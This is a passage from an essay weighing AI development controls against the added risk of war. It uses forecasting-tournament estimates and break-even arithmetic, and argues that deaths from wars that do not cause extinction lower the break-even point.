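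*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in the forecasting tournament who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Combining a pessimist's estimate of AI risk with an optimist's estimate of how severe a war would be can therefore produce a view that hardly anyone holds. It is safer to do the whole calculation with each person's own estimates and then compare the results.

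Finally, the formula leaves out deaths in wars that don't cause extinction. If a war would kill 100 million people without ending humanity's future, raising the risk of war by 2 percentage points would cause 2 million more deaths on average. For anyone who cares about those deaths, the controls stop being worthwhile at an added war risk somewhat below the break-even point.

Counting ordinary war deaths lowers the break-even by an amount that depends on how much existential risk a war would add. These examples again use a benefit of 0.1 points and count only the 8 billion people now alive. If a war adds 5 points of existential risk, including the 100 million deaths lowers the break-even from 2.1 points to about 1.7. If a war adds only 0.1 points, the break-even falls from more than 100 points to about 8. Including the deaths therefore makes the most difference for people who are most confident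 that humanity would survive a war. It makes less difference for anyone who also gives weight to future generations, because extinction then counts for more. Counting the deaths also removes the strange result that a war appears harmless if it delays AI long enough.
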